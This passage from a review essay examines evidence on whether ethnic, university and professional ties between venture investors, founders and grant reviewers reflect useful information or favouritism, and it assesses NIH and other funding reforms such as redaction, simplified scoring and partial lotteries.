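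Bengtsson and Hsu's definition is closer to the relationship of interest, but it leaves them with few cases. Their main analysis of IPOs covers 3,652 investments. If 5.2% of these were co-ethnic, as in the full sample, that is only about 190 investments, so the estimates are rough. The sample also includes only investments for which the database names at least one founder and one partner. Successful startups are more likely to report those names, which helps explain why so many startups in the sample went public.

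Their choice of controls may matter too. They compare startups with similar valuations, but co-ethnic investors tend to pay more. If a co-ethnic investor overpaid for a startup valued at $70 million, it will look like a failure next to others valued at $70 million, even if it did as well as an ordinary startup valued at $58 million.

Bengtsson and Hsu noticed the conflict when Hegde and Tumlinson's paper was still a draft, and attributed it to four differences in the samples. Two are the choice of ethnic groups and the inclusion of later hires. The third, they said, was that the draft covered foreign firms, but the later version describes its investors and executives as based in the United States. The fourth was that Hegde and Tumlinson included only investments where the investor took a board seat. This last difference makes the disagreement harder to explain, because Bengtsson and Hsu's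 results are most negative for those investments.

The choice of outcome doesn't resolve the disagreement either. When Bengtsson and Hsu counted acquisitions as well as IPOs, they found no clear effect across all investments. But where the investor had a board seat, co-ethnic startups were still 8 to 11 percentage points less likely to be acquired or go public. The other study found a clear benefit for a similar outcome and a similar kind of investment. Bengtsson and Hsu list differences that might explain this, but they don't show that any of them reverses the result.

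Neither study measures what investors earned. Tumlinson and Hegde estimate that a 2.5-percentage-point increase in the chance of an exit raises the expected return by around 27.5%. They advise caution because their figure relies on an earlier estimate that successful exits return 698% on average. The figure also ignores the price investors paid. Bengtsson and Hsu found average valuations of $70 million for co-ethnic investments and $58 million for others. At those valuations, $9 million buys about 11% of a company in a co-ethnic investment and 13% in others, so founders may receive part of any gain from the tie.

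Shared ethnicity clearly changes which startups get funded, but we can't tell from these studies whether it costs investors money. Tumlinson and Hegde's sample is much larger, so their result is less likely to be due to chance, but it may reflect whom successful companies hired as much as which founders investors chose.

### Investors and founders from the same university

The evidence on universities is more consistent, though most of it comes from a single study. Garfinkel and colleagues compared real deals with plausible alternatives. For example, they compared True Ventures' 2010 investment in Duo Security, a Michigan technology startup, with two others that raised similar rounds there that year, GamerSaloon and Local Orbit.

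The roughly 10% increase in the chance of an investment is an average across all deals. For a startup's first deal, when investors know least about it, Garfinkel and colleagues' estimates imply an increase of about 17%. In their version using startups from LinkedIn, most of which never raised venture money, a tie raised the chance by about a third. That comparison has fewer controls, but it suggests that studies of only funded startups may understate how much a tie helps.

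Deals are also 18% larger when a founder and an investor attended the same university, which adds about $3 million to the average deal of $17.8 million. The difference is greatest when they attended in overlapping years.

The best evidence that the ties themselves matter comes from partners leaving venture firms. After a partner leaves, the firm's chance of investing in startups from that partner's university falls by 2.8 percentage points, and the fall lasts at least three years. When the partner died or retired, the fall is 7.9 points, but the exact size is uncertain because there were only 140 such cases.

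Garfinkel and colleagues describe the 2.8-point fall as 68% of the average, but that average covers all universities, including many that no partner at the firm ever attended. In their February 2025 draft, which used a somewhat different method, a firm's chance of backing a startup from the partner's university fell by roughly a fifth, from about 11% before the partner left to just under 9% afterwards. The partner's remaining colleagues evidently keep some of the contacts or still like the same kind of startup.

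When a firm hires a partner, its investments in startups from that partner's university rise by about 7 points, but they were already rising before the hire. Firms may recruit people from universities where they are already finding startups, so partners' arrivals are weaker evidence than their departures.

Garfinkel and colleagues followed investments made up to 2016 and checked which startups had gone public by June 2021. Overall, 7.4% of investments led to an IPO, and connected ones were 2.7 percentage points more likely to do so than others in the same firm's portfolio. That works out to about nine IPOs per 100 connected startups, compared with six or seven per 100 others. If investors were mainly doing favours for fellow alumni, we would expect the connected startups to do worse.

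Ties also had a larger effect on both funding and IPOs when the founder came from a university with lower admission test scores. This fits the information explanation well. An investor learns something from a founder's Stanford degree even if she went elsewhere, but she may need to have attended a less famous university to recognise its best graduates.

Nearly all of the gain in IPOs came from founders and investors with MBAs from the same university, and other university ties made no measurable difference. MBA classmates do a lot of work together, so an investor may know which of them are good at business. But the listed controls do not include whether a founder has an MBA, so part of the gain could come from founders with MBAs being more likely to take a company public, whoever backs them.

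The effect of a shared university on the chance of an investment nearly doubles when the founder and investor attended in the same years, but these startups are no more likely to go public than those whose founder and investor attended at different times. The estimate is too rough to rule out a modest gain. Still, if investors learned a lot from knowing a founder as a student, they should choose better in these cases, so overlapping years may do more to create friendships than to inform investors about founders.

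The evidence on acquisitions is weak. Among individual startups, connected companies were 1.8 percentage points more likely to have a successful acquisition, a difference that could be due to chance. The accepted version of the paper also has a table of acquisitions within each firm's portfolio, but its main estimate and all its controls match those for IPOs to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error. The table's other columns show no clear benefit.

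### Choosing better or helping more

Sharing an ethnicity or university could improve results because the investor chooses better startups, or because investor and founder work together better after the deal. A funder that gives money and then leaves the recipient alone can benefit only from better choices. Hegde and Tumlinson attribute the gains from shared ethnicity largely to what happens after the investment. Garfinkel and colleagues think that shared universities mostly help investors choose.

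Garfinkel and colleagues looked at startups whose connected partner left the venture firm within three years of the investment. If these startups had been doing well because the partner advised or monitored them, they should have lost their advantage when the partner left, whereas an advantage that came from the partner choosing good startups should have lasted. The researchers found no significant fall in the chance of an IPO and concluded that ties improve selection.

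The logic is sound, but the test provides only weak evidence. Connected startups had an advantage of 3.6 percentage points, and the partner's departure reduced it by an estimated 2 points, with a standard error of 4.7. The data are compatible with losing the whole advantage or none of it. The partner may also have given the most useful help in the first year, or may still advise the founder after leaving.

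Tumlinson and Hegde instead used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a startup has a co-ethnic investor but does not otherwise affect its success. Their instrument was the average frequency of co-ethnic pairs among startups in the same state, industry and year. A founder who starts a company where such pairs are common is more likely to have a co-ethnic investor, whatever the company's quality.

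If shared ethnicity only helped investors pick better startups, this method should have produced a smaller effect than the ordinary comparison. Instead, the estimated gain in successful exits rose from about 3 percentage points to 12, or to 17 with a related instrument. Tumlinson and Hegde infer that co-ethnic investors pick startups that are somewhat weaker at first, but work with them well enough to more than make up for it.

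The instrument probably affects success in other ways, though. A boom in one state's software industry could attract many Indian and Chinese founders and investors while also making it easier to sell a company. The startups' success would then be wrongly attributed to shared ethnicity. This is more of a worry because the estimates that use instruments are five to seven times as large as the ordinary one. The ordinary comparison was already positive, so the instruments don't explain the disagreement with Bengtsson and Hsu, who used none and acknowledge that they can't separate selection from what happens later.

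Fisman and colleagues' study of an Indian bank separates the two much better. Founders and investors choose each other, but the bank's rotation policy determined which borrowers dealt with an officer of their own religion or caste. Repayment is also a clearer outcome than a startup's exit.

The American Economic Association's summary of the study reports that new loans to a group fell immediately when an officer of a different background replaced one from that group, but didn't change when one outsider replaced another. Fisman and colleagues also found that officers asked their own group for less collateral. These borrowers repaid better even though they had less to lose by defaulting, so favouritism alone probably doesn't explain the lending. They continued to repay better after the officer had moved to another branch and could no longer chase late payments, so most of the benefit probably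 came from knowing whom to lend to.

This makes it more plausible that shared ethnicity can carry useful information, as Tumlinson and Hegde's model assumes, but it is stronger evidence for better selection than for better cooperation. It also doesn't show that American venture investors have the same advantage. A loan officer needs to know who will repay, and people may know that about members of their own community. A venture investor has to guess which unproven companies will become very valuable, and a shared background may reveal little about that.

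### The missing test of marginal investments

The 2.7-point advantage for startups with university ties is an average, so it could hide a few weak companies that investors backed as favours.

Garfinkel and colleagues once reported, in the abstract of their February 2025 draft, that even marginal startups, the ones investors were least sure about, did better if they had a university tie. They tested this using the total venture money going into a startup's industry in the year of the deal. When money is plentiful, startups raise more than they otherwise would, and investors would probably have held back the extra dollars in a leaner year. The researchers estimated how much this extra money raised the chance of an IPO. If investors had a lower bar for fellow alumni, the extra money should have helped connected startups less. It helped them slightly more, and a difference of that size would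 arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

The version the journal accepted in August 2025 and the published article both omit this test from the abstract and the results, and neither gives a reason. The accepted version includes thanks to the editor and an anonymous referee for their guidance, so the test may have been dropped during peer review, but this is a guess.

The test had serious weaknesses. It compared additional dollars, most of which went to startups that would have raised some money anyway, so it provided little evidence about founders who only just got a deal. It also relied on the assumption that an influx of venture money affects IPOs only by making deals larger. But when venture investors are excited about an industry, stock market investors often are too, which makes it easier to go public. This would affect both connected and unconnected startups, but not necessarily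 equally.

Garfinkel and colleagues made other claims more cautious in the same revision. In the draft's abstract, they wrote that partner turnover showed "a causal link" between university ties and funding, and in the later one they wrote that it confirms "a direct link". They also removed a second test that had used universities' admissions policies as an instrument. The published results still make widespread favouritism unlikely, because investors would have to offset it with very good choices elsewhere in the portfolio. But the results don't show that investors apply the same standard to fellow alumni and strangers.

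### Normal returns and unequal access

Investors can choose well and still leave many good founders without a fair chance. In Garfinkel and colleagues' data, for example, founders from universities with legacy admissions are 30 percentage points more likely than other founders to have an investor from their own university. The difference is still 19 points after adjusting for test scores, whether the university is public, and features of the deal.

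Startups founded by graduates of legacy universities go public about as often as those of founders from other universities with similar test scores. Garfinkel and colleagues take this as evidence against both heavy favouritism and better startups, and conclude that legacy universities have unusually useful networks. The comparison is weak evidence, though. If ties raise the chance of an IPO by 2.7 points and are 19 to 30 points more common at legacy universities, the overall IPO rate there should be only 0.5 to 0.8 points higher. Both that difference and the damage from moderate favouritism would be too small to see on a chart.

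Students at legacy universities also tend to come from better-off families. Their average family income is $103,000, compared with $80,000 at other universities, and 20% are the first in their family to attend college, compared with 30%. The racial difference is smaller, with Black and Hispanic students making up 19% of students at legacy universities and 22% at the others. These figures are for students, and the founders among them may come from even richer families.

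The advantage also shows up among startups that have not yet raised any money. Using data on 71,509 startups, Garfinkel and colleagues measured the share of deals in each founder's industry that had a lead investor from the founder's university. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the startup was about 0.9 percentage points more likely to raise venture money by the end of the year after its founding, compared with an average of 23.5%. The effect was largest for founders from universities with lower test scores, but these founders are often the least likely to find an investor from their own university, because those universities tend to have few investors among their graduates. Half of the universities that had produced any lead investors in the data had three or fewer, while one had 395.

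An investor has little reason to fix this. Suppose two founders have equally promising startups, but she can recognise the promise only in the one who went to her university. If she backs that founder and turns down the other, she has invested well given what she knew and broken no rule. Most of the loss falls on the other founder, who was turned down for a reason that had nothing to do with the startup.

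The same information advantage could help outsiders if funders hired people who know them. According to the American Economic Association, Daniel Paravisini, one of the researchers on the Indian study, recalled a business student who planned to open a few small banks in Harlem whose loan officers would all come from Black and Hispanic communities.

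## Whether investors who resemble one another decide worse together

Venture investors tend to bring in co-investors who resemble them, and in the main study of this, the companies that similar investors backed together went public less often than other companies. These ties are between investors, and neither investor needs a tie to the founder. The ties matter because co-investors usually sit on the company's board together, where they choose the chief executive and set the strategy. An investor with doubts has to raise them in front of the others, who may be friends.

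### How investors choose their partners

For *The Cost of Friendship*, Gompers and colleagues collected the education and past employers of 3,510 venture capitalists who invested in 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003. They inferred ethnicity mainly from surnames and counted four minority groups: East Asian, Indian, Jewish and Middle Eastern. They could not identify African Americans this way.

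They found 17,473 pairs of investors who were backing a company together for the first time, at least one of whom had been among its earliest investors. For comparison, they constructed pairs that could have formed but didn't. For each real pair, they kept the early investor and replaced the partner with someone from another firm who had invested in the same industry within 30 days and had never worked with the early investor. This produced about two million possible pairs, and they drew 50,000 of them. The results were similar when they considered only replacements from the real partner's own firm, so which firms work together doesn't fully explain the pattern.

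The table shows how much each similarity changed the chance that two investors paired up and the chance that the company they funded went public. On average, 21% of the pairs' investments led to an IPO.

| What both investors have | Chance of pairing up | Chance of an IPO | IPOs per 100 investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ethnic minority group | 22.8% higher | 25% lower | 16 |
| The same undergraduate college | 42.5% higher | 22% lower | 16 |
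| A past employer in common | 64% higher | 18% lower | 17 |
| The same university, for any degree | 20.5% higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| A degree from a top university | 8.5% higher | 11% higher | 23 |

The pairing figures depend on the size of the comparison group. About one in four pairs in the sample was real, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of all two million possible pairs. If the larger pool were used for comparison, the same data would imply that belonging to the same minority group makes a pairing about a third more likely.

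Some of the apparent attraction between graduates of top universities is attraction between graduates of the same university. The estimated attraction fell by almost half once Gompers and colleagues accounted for shared universities and ethnicity.

### How their companies did

About 16 in 100 investments made by two people from the same minority group led to an IPO, five fewer than average. Individual minority investors did as well as anyone else, and so did pairs with one minority member. The shortfall appeared only when both investors belonged to the same minority group. It was largest for East Asian pairs, who had about eight IPOs per 100 investments.

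Ability, unlike similarity, improved results. Having one graduate of a top university in the pair raised the chance of an IPO by about 9%, and having a second raised it by another 11%. By these estimates, an investor who was a Stanford undergraduate would do best with a partner from Harvard, next best with one from a less famous college, and worst with another from Stanford. The Stanford partner ranks last because the loss from a shared college (almost five percentage points) is about twice the gain from a second top degree.

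Gompers and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an investor they call Mr. A, who grew up in Israel and studied at MIT. He made 14 joint investments. Nine were with partners who shared only his elite education, and four of those companies went public. The other five included a Jewish co-investor, and none of those companies went public. This example is weak evidence, since four IPOs distributed at random among the 14 investments would all fall among those nine about one time in eight.

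Investors also kept going back to partners like themselves, so if similarity lowers returns, they don't seem to have learned to avoid it. Among pairs who had worked together at least once, those with more ties in common made more joint investments, though shared top degrees made no difference.

The results for education are harder to explain. Gompers and colleagues suggest that a shared college does more harm than a shared university because college classmates are more likely to know each other. But MBA classmates know each other well too, and a shared business school had no effect on IPOs.

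### Weaker companies or worse decisions

Investors who resemble one another could do worse because they pick weaker companies. An investor may lower her standards for the pleasure of working with a friend, and a friend may be the only person she can persuade to join a doubtful deal. The founders of a weak company also have less power to insist on a more varied board.

Alternatively, similar investors may pick equally good companies and then manage them badly. Psychologists call it groupthink when a group wants agreement so much that it stops examining its decisions. Two old college friends on a board might both put off replacing a failing chief executive because neither wants to start an argument.

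The difference matters to founders because a good company can fail if friends on its board make worse decisions together. If friends only pick weaker companies, a company's prospects don't depend on who its investors are once it has the money.

To separate the two explanations, Gompers and colleagues adjusted for four signs of a company's quality at the time of the investment: whether its founder had started a venture-backed company before, its stage of development, the funding round and its press coverage. Each additional tie between two investors lowered the chance of an IPO by about 3.0 percentage points before the adjustment and 2.5 points after it. They attribute the 17% of the effect that disappeared to worse companies and the remaining 83% to worse decisions after the investment.

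That split is only as accurate as the four measures. Investors also look at the product, the accounts and the founders' character, none of which the researchers could observe. Even together with the industry, the year and the investment firm, the four measures explained only 22% of the variation in which companies went public, although much of the rest may have been luck. If the weaknesses the researchers couldn't see were twice as important as those they could, worse companies would account for about half of the harm. The 83% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of the harm due to bad decisions.

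They also used the similarity between the two investors' colleagues as an instrument, excluding anyone who worked on the deal. Venture firms tend to hire people like their existing partners, so if the colleagues at the two firms are alike, the two investors probably are too. But colleagues who had nothing to do with the company shouldn't have affected its quality.

This method also found that similarity was harmful. It helps rule out the possibility that weak companies end up with investors who resemble each other because nobody else wants them. It is less useful for telling bad choices from bad management, because two investors who are alike for reasons unrelated to the company may still accept a weaker company to work together. Gompers and colleagues report that the instrument was unrelated to company quality, which counts against this possibility, but they could check only the aspects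 of quality they had measured.

The size of the estimate is also a reason for caution. It implies that one additional tie lowers the chance of an IPO by about 12 percentage points, more than half the average chance, and the margin of error is nearly as large. With the same method, the advantage of top degrees was no longer distinguishable from zero, so that advantage may simply reflect able pairs getting into better companies.

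Another test split companies by how promising they looked at the time of the investment. Each additional tie between investors lowered the chance of going public by about four percentage points in the more promising half and by less than one point in the other half. Gompers and colleagues take this as evidence that investors with ties made bad decisions after investing, because if the problem were that they chose weak companies, the effect should not be largest among strong ones. But companies that look weak rarely go public anyway, so their chances have less room to fall.

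These numbers all come from the 2012 working paper, and the exact percentages may have changed in the article published in 2016. In that article, Gompers and colleagues again conclude that similarity reduces the chance of success, most likely through poor decisions after the investment. They also find that the harm is greatest in early-stage investments. This fits the groupthink explanation, because a young company has more big decisions ahead of it. It is harder to reconcile with the working paper's result for promising companies, because later-stage companies score higher on that paper's measure of promise.

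### Worse results or safer ones

In the working paper, only an IPO counts as a success, yet 40% of the investments ended in an acquisition. Some of those companies were presumably failing when they were sold, but other sales must have made money. If similar investors prefer to sell a company early for a good price, this measure would make their caution look like bad judgment.

Some evidence for this comes from investors who have worked together before. Wang, Pahnke and McDonald (2022) studied almost 11,000 American startups and found that the more a startup's investors had worked together, the more likely it was to be acquired. Startups whose investors were new to each other were much more likely to reach an IPO but also more likely to fail, according to Columbia Business School, where Wang works. Familiar partners share information quickly and have a proven way of doing things, which the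 school's summary suggests leads them to a safer exit.

Having worked together and having similar backgrounds are different things, but they are correlated in Gompers and colleagues' data. Familiarity also seems to help up to a point. *The effects of prior co-investments on the performance of venture capitalist syndicates* studied 4,550 American startups, counting both acquisitions and IPOs as successes, and found that the chance of success rose with the number of earlier joint investments and then fell.

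Other evidence is more favourable to similar investors. Bubna, Das and Prabhala's *Venture Capital Communities* (2019) used three decades of data to find clusters of investment firms that often work together. Firms in a cluster tend to be alike in age, connections and style of investing. Startups funded from within a cluster matured faster and were more innovative, especially early-stage companies, where the 2016 article finds similarity most harmful. The results may differ because the kinds of similarity differ. Two firms that both specialise in young biotechnology companies share useful knowledge, whereas two people from the same college may share little besides friends and habits.

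### Well-connected firms

Venture capital firms with better networks do better, which is a reason for investors not to avoid networks. Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu (2007), in *Whom You Know Matters*, found that funds run by better-connected firms bring a larger share of their companies to an IPO or a sale. The companies they back are also more likely to survive to their next round of funding.

The working paper, *Who You Know Matters* (2004), covers 3,469 funds raised between 1980 and 1999. In one of its measures, a firm's score depends on how many other firms it has invested with and on how well connected those firms are:

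a firm's score = a × (the sum of its partners' scores),

where a is the same number for every firm in the network. Suppose firm C has invested with A, B and D, A and B have also invested with each other, and D has worked only with C. Then C scores 0.61, A and B score 0.52 each, and D scores 0.28. D gets even that much only because its one partner is the best-connected firm.

An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a rise of 2.3 percentage points in the share of successful exits, from an average of about 34%. Firms might also become well connected because they are successful, so Hochberg and colleagues measured connections in the five years before a fund started and the fund's results afterward. The difference remained about as large after they accounted for the performance of the firm's previous fund. This makes it less likely that success explains the connections,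 but a firm that is good at choosing companies could still attract partners before its record shows that skill.

This result is compatible with similar investors doing worse together, because a network score measures how many good partners a firm has, whatever their backgrounds. New Enterprise Associates, for example, invested alongside 369 other firms in the late 1990s, and it is unlikely to have built a network that large from its partners' college friends. Gompers and colleagues also found that investors did better together when their firms had a history of joint investments going back at least three years. Long relationships between firms therefore seem to help performance, even though personal similarity between the individuals on a deal seems to hurt it.

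### Ties to founders and ties among investors

The venture capital results may differ because a tie between an investor and a founder has different effects from a tie between two investors. An investor who resembles a founder may know something about her that other investors don't, while two investors who resemble each other are likely to know the same things and to be slow to contradict each other. None of these studies tested this interpretation directly.

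Suppose each of two investors has a 70% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a company's plans. If they notice things independently, both will miss the flaw only 9% of the time. If they are so alike that they always notice the same things, they will miss it 30% of the time, as often as one investor alone. The result is just as bad if the second investor sees the flaw but keeps quiet to avoid embarrassing a friend.

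The interpretation fits two findings. Garfinkel and colleagues found that university ties to founders come with more IPOs, and Tumlinson and Hegde found a similar result for ethnicity. It is harder to reconcile with Bengtsson and Hsu's finding that co-ethnic investments led to fewer IPOs. Outcomes in their study were worst when the investor had a board seat, and investors and founders on the same board also make decisions together. A tie could therefore help an investor choose a founder but later make her too slow to challenge him. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain both gains and losses from the same tie needs a stricter test than these studies provide.

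Another reason for doubt comes from an experiment in which more than 3,000 MBA students built startups in a course, reported by Calder-Wang, Gompers and Huang in *Diversity and Performance in Entrepreneurial Teams*. Some cohorts chose their own teammates, and they strongly preferred people of their own gender, race and ethnicity. In other cohorts, a computer assigned the teams at random, and the teams that were more diverse in gender and race did worse. Diversity did less harm when students had chosen their teams. Founders who have to work together every day may gain more from getting along than investors who meet at board meetings. Even so, this is the only randomised evidence here, and it does not support the idea that similar people decide worse together.

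A better test would record both investors' ties to the founder and their similarity to one another for the same investments. If the interpretation is right, one investor's tie to the founder should help most when the other investors don't share it, and similarity among investors should do harm even when none of them has a tie to the founder. The study would need to measure what investors earned, or at least count profitable acquisitions, to distinguish bad judgement from caution.

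Researchers could use board changes to distinguish bad choices of company from bad management. When an investor dies or retires and a colleague with a different background takes over the seat, the board changes but the company is the same. The company should then start to do better if the old board had too little dissent, but not if it was a poor choice from the start. Such cases are rare, so an experiment might be more practical. Researchers could randomly assign investors to similar or dissimilar pairs, give every pair the same business plans with serious flaws planted in them, and count the flaws each pair raised.

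## Which funding rules limit favouritism without losing information

The people who favour an applicant are often the people who know most about the applicant's work, so a rule that prevents favouritism can also discard what they know. In Li's simulation, ignoring ties to permanent reviewers would have reduced citations to NIH-funded work by about 3%. A good rule removes a lot of bias and discards little knowledge. Funders have tested some rules much better than others.

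### Hiding who the applicant is

The best test of hiding applicants' identities comes from the NIH. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 1,200 R01 applications that the NIH had reviewed in 2014 and 2015. Of these, 400 came from Black scientists, 400 came from white scientists with similar scores, fields, career stages and employers, and 400 were chosen at random from white scientists' applications.

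A contractor's staff removed names, employers and other clues to applicants' identities. Six new reviewers then read each application, three in its original form and three in redacted form. They worked alone, scored it from 1 (best) to 9, and afterwards guessed who the applicant was.

Redaction partly hid applicants' identities. Reviewers correctly guessed that a Black applicant was Black 58% of the time with the original application and 28% with the redacted one. In about 22% of redacted reviews, they could still name the scientist or research group. This was more common for the random white sample (27%) than for Black applicants (19%), probably because established scientists are easier to recognise.

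| Applicants | Average score, original | Average score, redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

The score gap between Black and white applicants roughly halved, but only because white applicants' scores got worse. The evidence for this pattern is moderate. Nakamura and colleagues preregistered a test on the matched sample, and its result was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The same test on the random sample gave a significant result, but they had not preregistered it.

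Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reviewers may give a well-known scientist or university better scores than the proposal deserves (a halo effect). Or the redacted proposals may have lacked detail, because a leading expert in a technique might not describe it fully if she expects her name to reassure reviewers. If the second explanation is right, the effect of redaction would fade once applicants knew that reviewers wouldn't see their names, because they would write fuller proposals.

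Later results could help show whether the names were useful. The names had carried real information if the original scores predicted a project's publications better than the redacted scores did, and had mostly misled reviewers if the redacted scores predicted them better. Nakamura and colleagues did not make this comparison, but Li's method of matching applications to later papers might make it possible.

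Redaction by staff also takes a lot of time. Each application took 2 to 8 hours to redact and another 2 to 4 hours to check. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports 33,640 applications in the May 2026 round, so redacting and checking them all would have taken about 135,000 to 400,000 hours. Applicants could redact their own applications with much less work.

A funder could also hide applicants' names until reviewers have scored the science, then show reviewers each applicant's record and have them score again. This keeps the information in the record and shows how much it changed each reviewer's score. According to slides from the University of Kentucky, federal regulations require NIH reviewers to evaluate the investigator and the institution, so the NIH could not hide applicants' identities throughout the review.

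### Scoring against set criteria

The NIH has instead tried to limit how much reputation counts. For most research grant applications due on or after 25 January 2025, reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the investigator or the institution, only judge whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for the project, and they must explain any gap. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* says this should reduce the undue influence of general scientific reputation, although reviewers still consider expertise and resources in the overall score.

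The investigator and institution scores already had very little direct influence on the overall score. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026) compares about 31,000 preliminary reviews from just before the change with about 31,000 from the first round after it. Before the change, with the other scores held equal, an investigator score one standard deviation better was associated with an overall score only 0.05 standard deviations better. The figure was 0.01 for the institution and 0.65 for the research approach. After the change, it was 0.02 for expertise and resources together.

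So if reputation mattered much before 2025, it probably did so by influencing the other scores. Dropping the investigator score doesn't prevent this, because a reviewer who admires an applicant may still find the applicant's methods more convincing, just as a low opinion could have affected all five criterion scores that Erosheva and colleagues studied.

The framework may also leave more room for reviewers to favour their own fields. The NIH now tells reviewers that the importance score limits how good the overall score can be. In Jacobson's data, significance and innovation together had a weight of about 0.34 before the change, and the new importance score has a weight of 0.46. Reviewers can check methods against shared standards, but judgements of importance depend more on which questions a reviewer cares about. A panel member who overrates her own field therefore has more influence through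 that score than before.

The framework probably loses little information. A brilliant team is more likely to succeed than an adequate one, and although reviewers can no longer record that difference separately, they can still reflect it in the overall score. There is also little evidence that the framework has helped. Jacobson's comparison is not a trial, and it doesn't report whether applicants from less famous institutions now get better scores. NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026) links to four video excerpts from interviews with panel chairs, but the chairs' impressions can't establish who gained.

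### How scores turn into awards

Fairer scores help less if the people who choose which grants to fund give those scores less weight. Since January 2026, NIH institutes no longer rely on paylines, the score cut-offs that about half of them used to set. The new policy (NIH, 2025) also tells institutes to consider how much NIH funding an applicant already has, which could help newcomers compete with well-funded insiders.

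Since a government shutdown in late 2025 caused the NIH to cancel hundreds of review meetings, most panels have also discussed only about a third of applications. The middle third are labelled "competitive but not discussed", and institutes can still fund them, even though only the assigned reviewers have examined them closely. The NIH has extended this arrangement to the January 2027 round because of record numbers of applications.

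In August 2026, NIH proposed going further by hiding final overall scores from applicants, institute staff and directors. Panels would still score applications, but these groups would see only whether an application was in the top quarter ("most competitive"), in the second quarter ("competitive") or not discussed. NIH argues that scores can't reliably separate similar applications, and that the National Science Foundation and other large funders already use categories.

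This would make small favours by panel members less valuable, since moving a friend from the 12th percentile to the 10th would change nothing. But the views of institute staff would matter more. If 13% of applications won funding, as in fiscal year 2025, and all the winners came from the top quarter, staff would choose about half of that group without knowing how the panel had ranked it. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects that review would become more of an eligibility screen, and that outsiders would find it harder to see when a decision departed from the panel's judgement.

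That objection is strong. Earlier research found that institute staff added little to the racial gap in awards, but staff mostly followed the scores at the time, so the finding is little evidence of what they would do with more discretion. The NIH could answer part of the objection by publishing the scores after the awards, so that researchers could check whether applicants with ties to staff had been funded ahead of applicants with better scores and no ties.

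### Recusal and limits on service

Canadian panels gave higher scores to applications on which a member had a conflict of interest, even after that member had left the room. This may be because recusal removes the member's vote but not the other reviewers' goodwill toward her. Sending such applications to a different panel would probably work better, because its reviewers don't expect to work with the applicant's colleague again. The disadvantage is that the other panel may know less about the subject.

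A broad recusal rule would lose much more information. If the NIH excluded everyone who had cited an applicant, it would lose reviewers whose knowledge helps panels find strong projects, according to Li's evidence. Experts in the same subject with no tie to the applicant could replace some of this knowledge, but they tend to score more harshly, and a small field such as AI safety may have no such experts.

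A funder could instead let a reviewer with ties to an applicant share information but not vote. She would declare the tie and write down what she knows, such as whether the applicant finished an earlier project, and the other reviewers would decide how much to trust her. In Li's model, advice from a moderately biased expert is still worth following, and it should be worth more when the committee knows about the bias. This seems a sensible compromise, but it is based on theory and needs to be tested.

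Limiting how often reviewers serve is another way to restrict favours between regular colleagues. Jacobson examined 12 years of NIH service, covering 36 rounds of review. Only 0.5% of reviewers had attended 73 or more meetings, over two per round, but people guilty of tampering with review were disproportionately common among those who served most. Frequent reviewers also had more opportunities to tamper, so this doesn't prove that frequent service corrupts people. A cap of 36 meetings over 12 years would affect only about 4% of reviewers and probably lose little expertise.

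### Mixed panels and independent scores

The NIH has also changed who sits on its panels. According to Jacobson, full professors fell from 73.5% of appointed members in 2019 to 45.5% in 2024, while associate professors rose from 20.7% to 43.8%. This shift may bring in reviewers with newer methods and fewer old alliances, but Jacobson gives no evidence on whether it changed scores or awards.

If all panel members favour their compatriots, as reviewers at the European Research Council (ERC) tended to, a more varied panel spreads the favouritism across more applicants without making any member impartial. That is fairer than favouring only one group, but small groups will still rarely have anyone on the panel. Appointing members for their background may also leave a funder with people who know less about the proposals.

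Changing how a panel votes might do more to limit favouritism. If a decision needs a two-thirds majority, a small group of friends can't win the vote without convincing many others. The home-town advantage in the Chinese academies almost disappeared after they adopted this rule, but they began publishing nominees' names at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered.

Funders can also ask reviewers to record their scores before they hear from one another. The Chinese academies' mail evaluations showed no home-town advantage, which suggests that independent scoring protects reviewers from social pressure.

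Independent scoring does not remove preferences that reviewers already have. ERC reviewers favoured compatriots in scores they gave alone, and the reviewers in the NIH redaction experiment never met, yet white applicants still scored better. If the panel meets afterwards, independent scoring loses almost no information, since experts can still explain what others missed. A funder can also use the early scores to check whose scores moved towards whose, and ask for a written reason when advocacy by an applicant's friend rescues a weak application.

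### Partial lotteries

A partial lottery limits favouritism by making the final selection random. Reviewers first reject weak applications, and the funder then draws the winners from the rest. Some funders award grants to the best applications directly and draw lots only among those in the middle. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* reports that fairness is funders' strongest reason for trying partial lotteries.

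Since 2022, the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its £10,000 Small Research Grants by lottery among applications that its fellows judge to meet a quality threshold. About 60% pass. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 per round. The share of applications from researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Black researchers' share of applications rose from 3% to 4%, and their share of awards rose from 2% to 3%.

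Most of that change came from who applied. If Asian applicants' relative success had stayed the same, their larger share of applications would still have raised their share of awards to about 16%. Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) suggest a larger change in selection. Non-white researchers' share of applications rose from 25% to 35%, and their share of awards rose from 19% to 34%. With the same relative success as before, they would have received about 27% of awards. The two sets of figures use different categories, so it is hard to know how much the lottery contributed.

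Applications might have become more diverse even without the lottery. To check, *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes over the same period. It found that the lottery attracted about 500 additional applicants a year, with an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. This is fairly good evidence that some people had stayed away because they didn't expect a fair chance, which is the loss Li worried about in fields that look "clubby".

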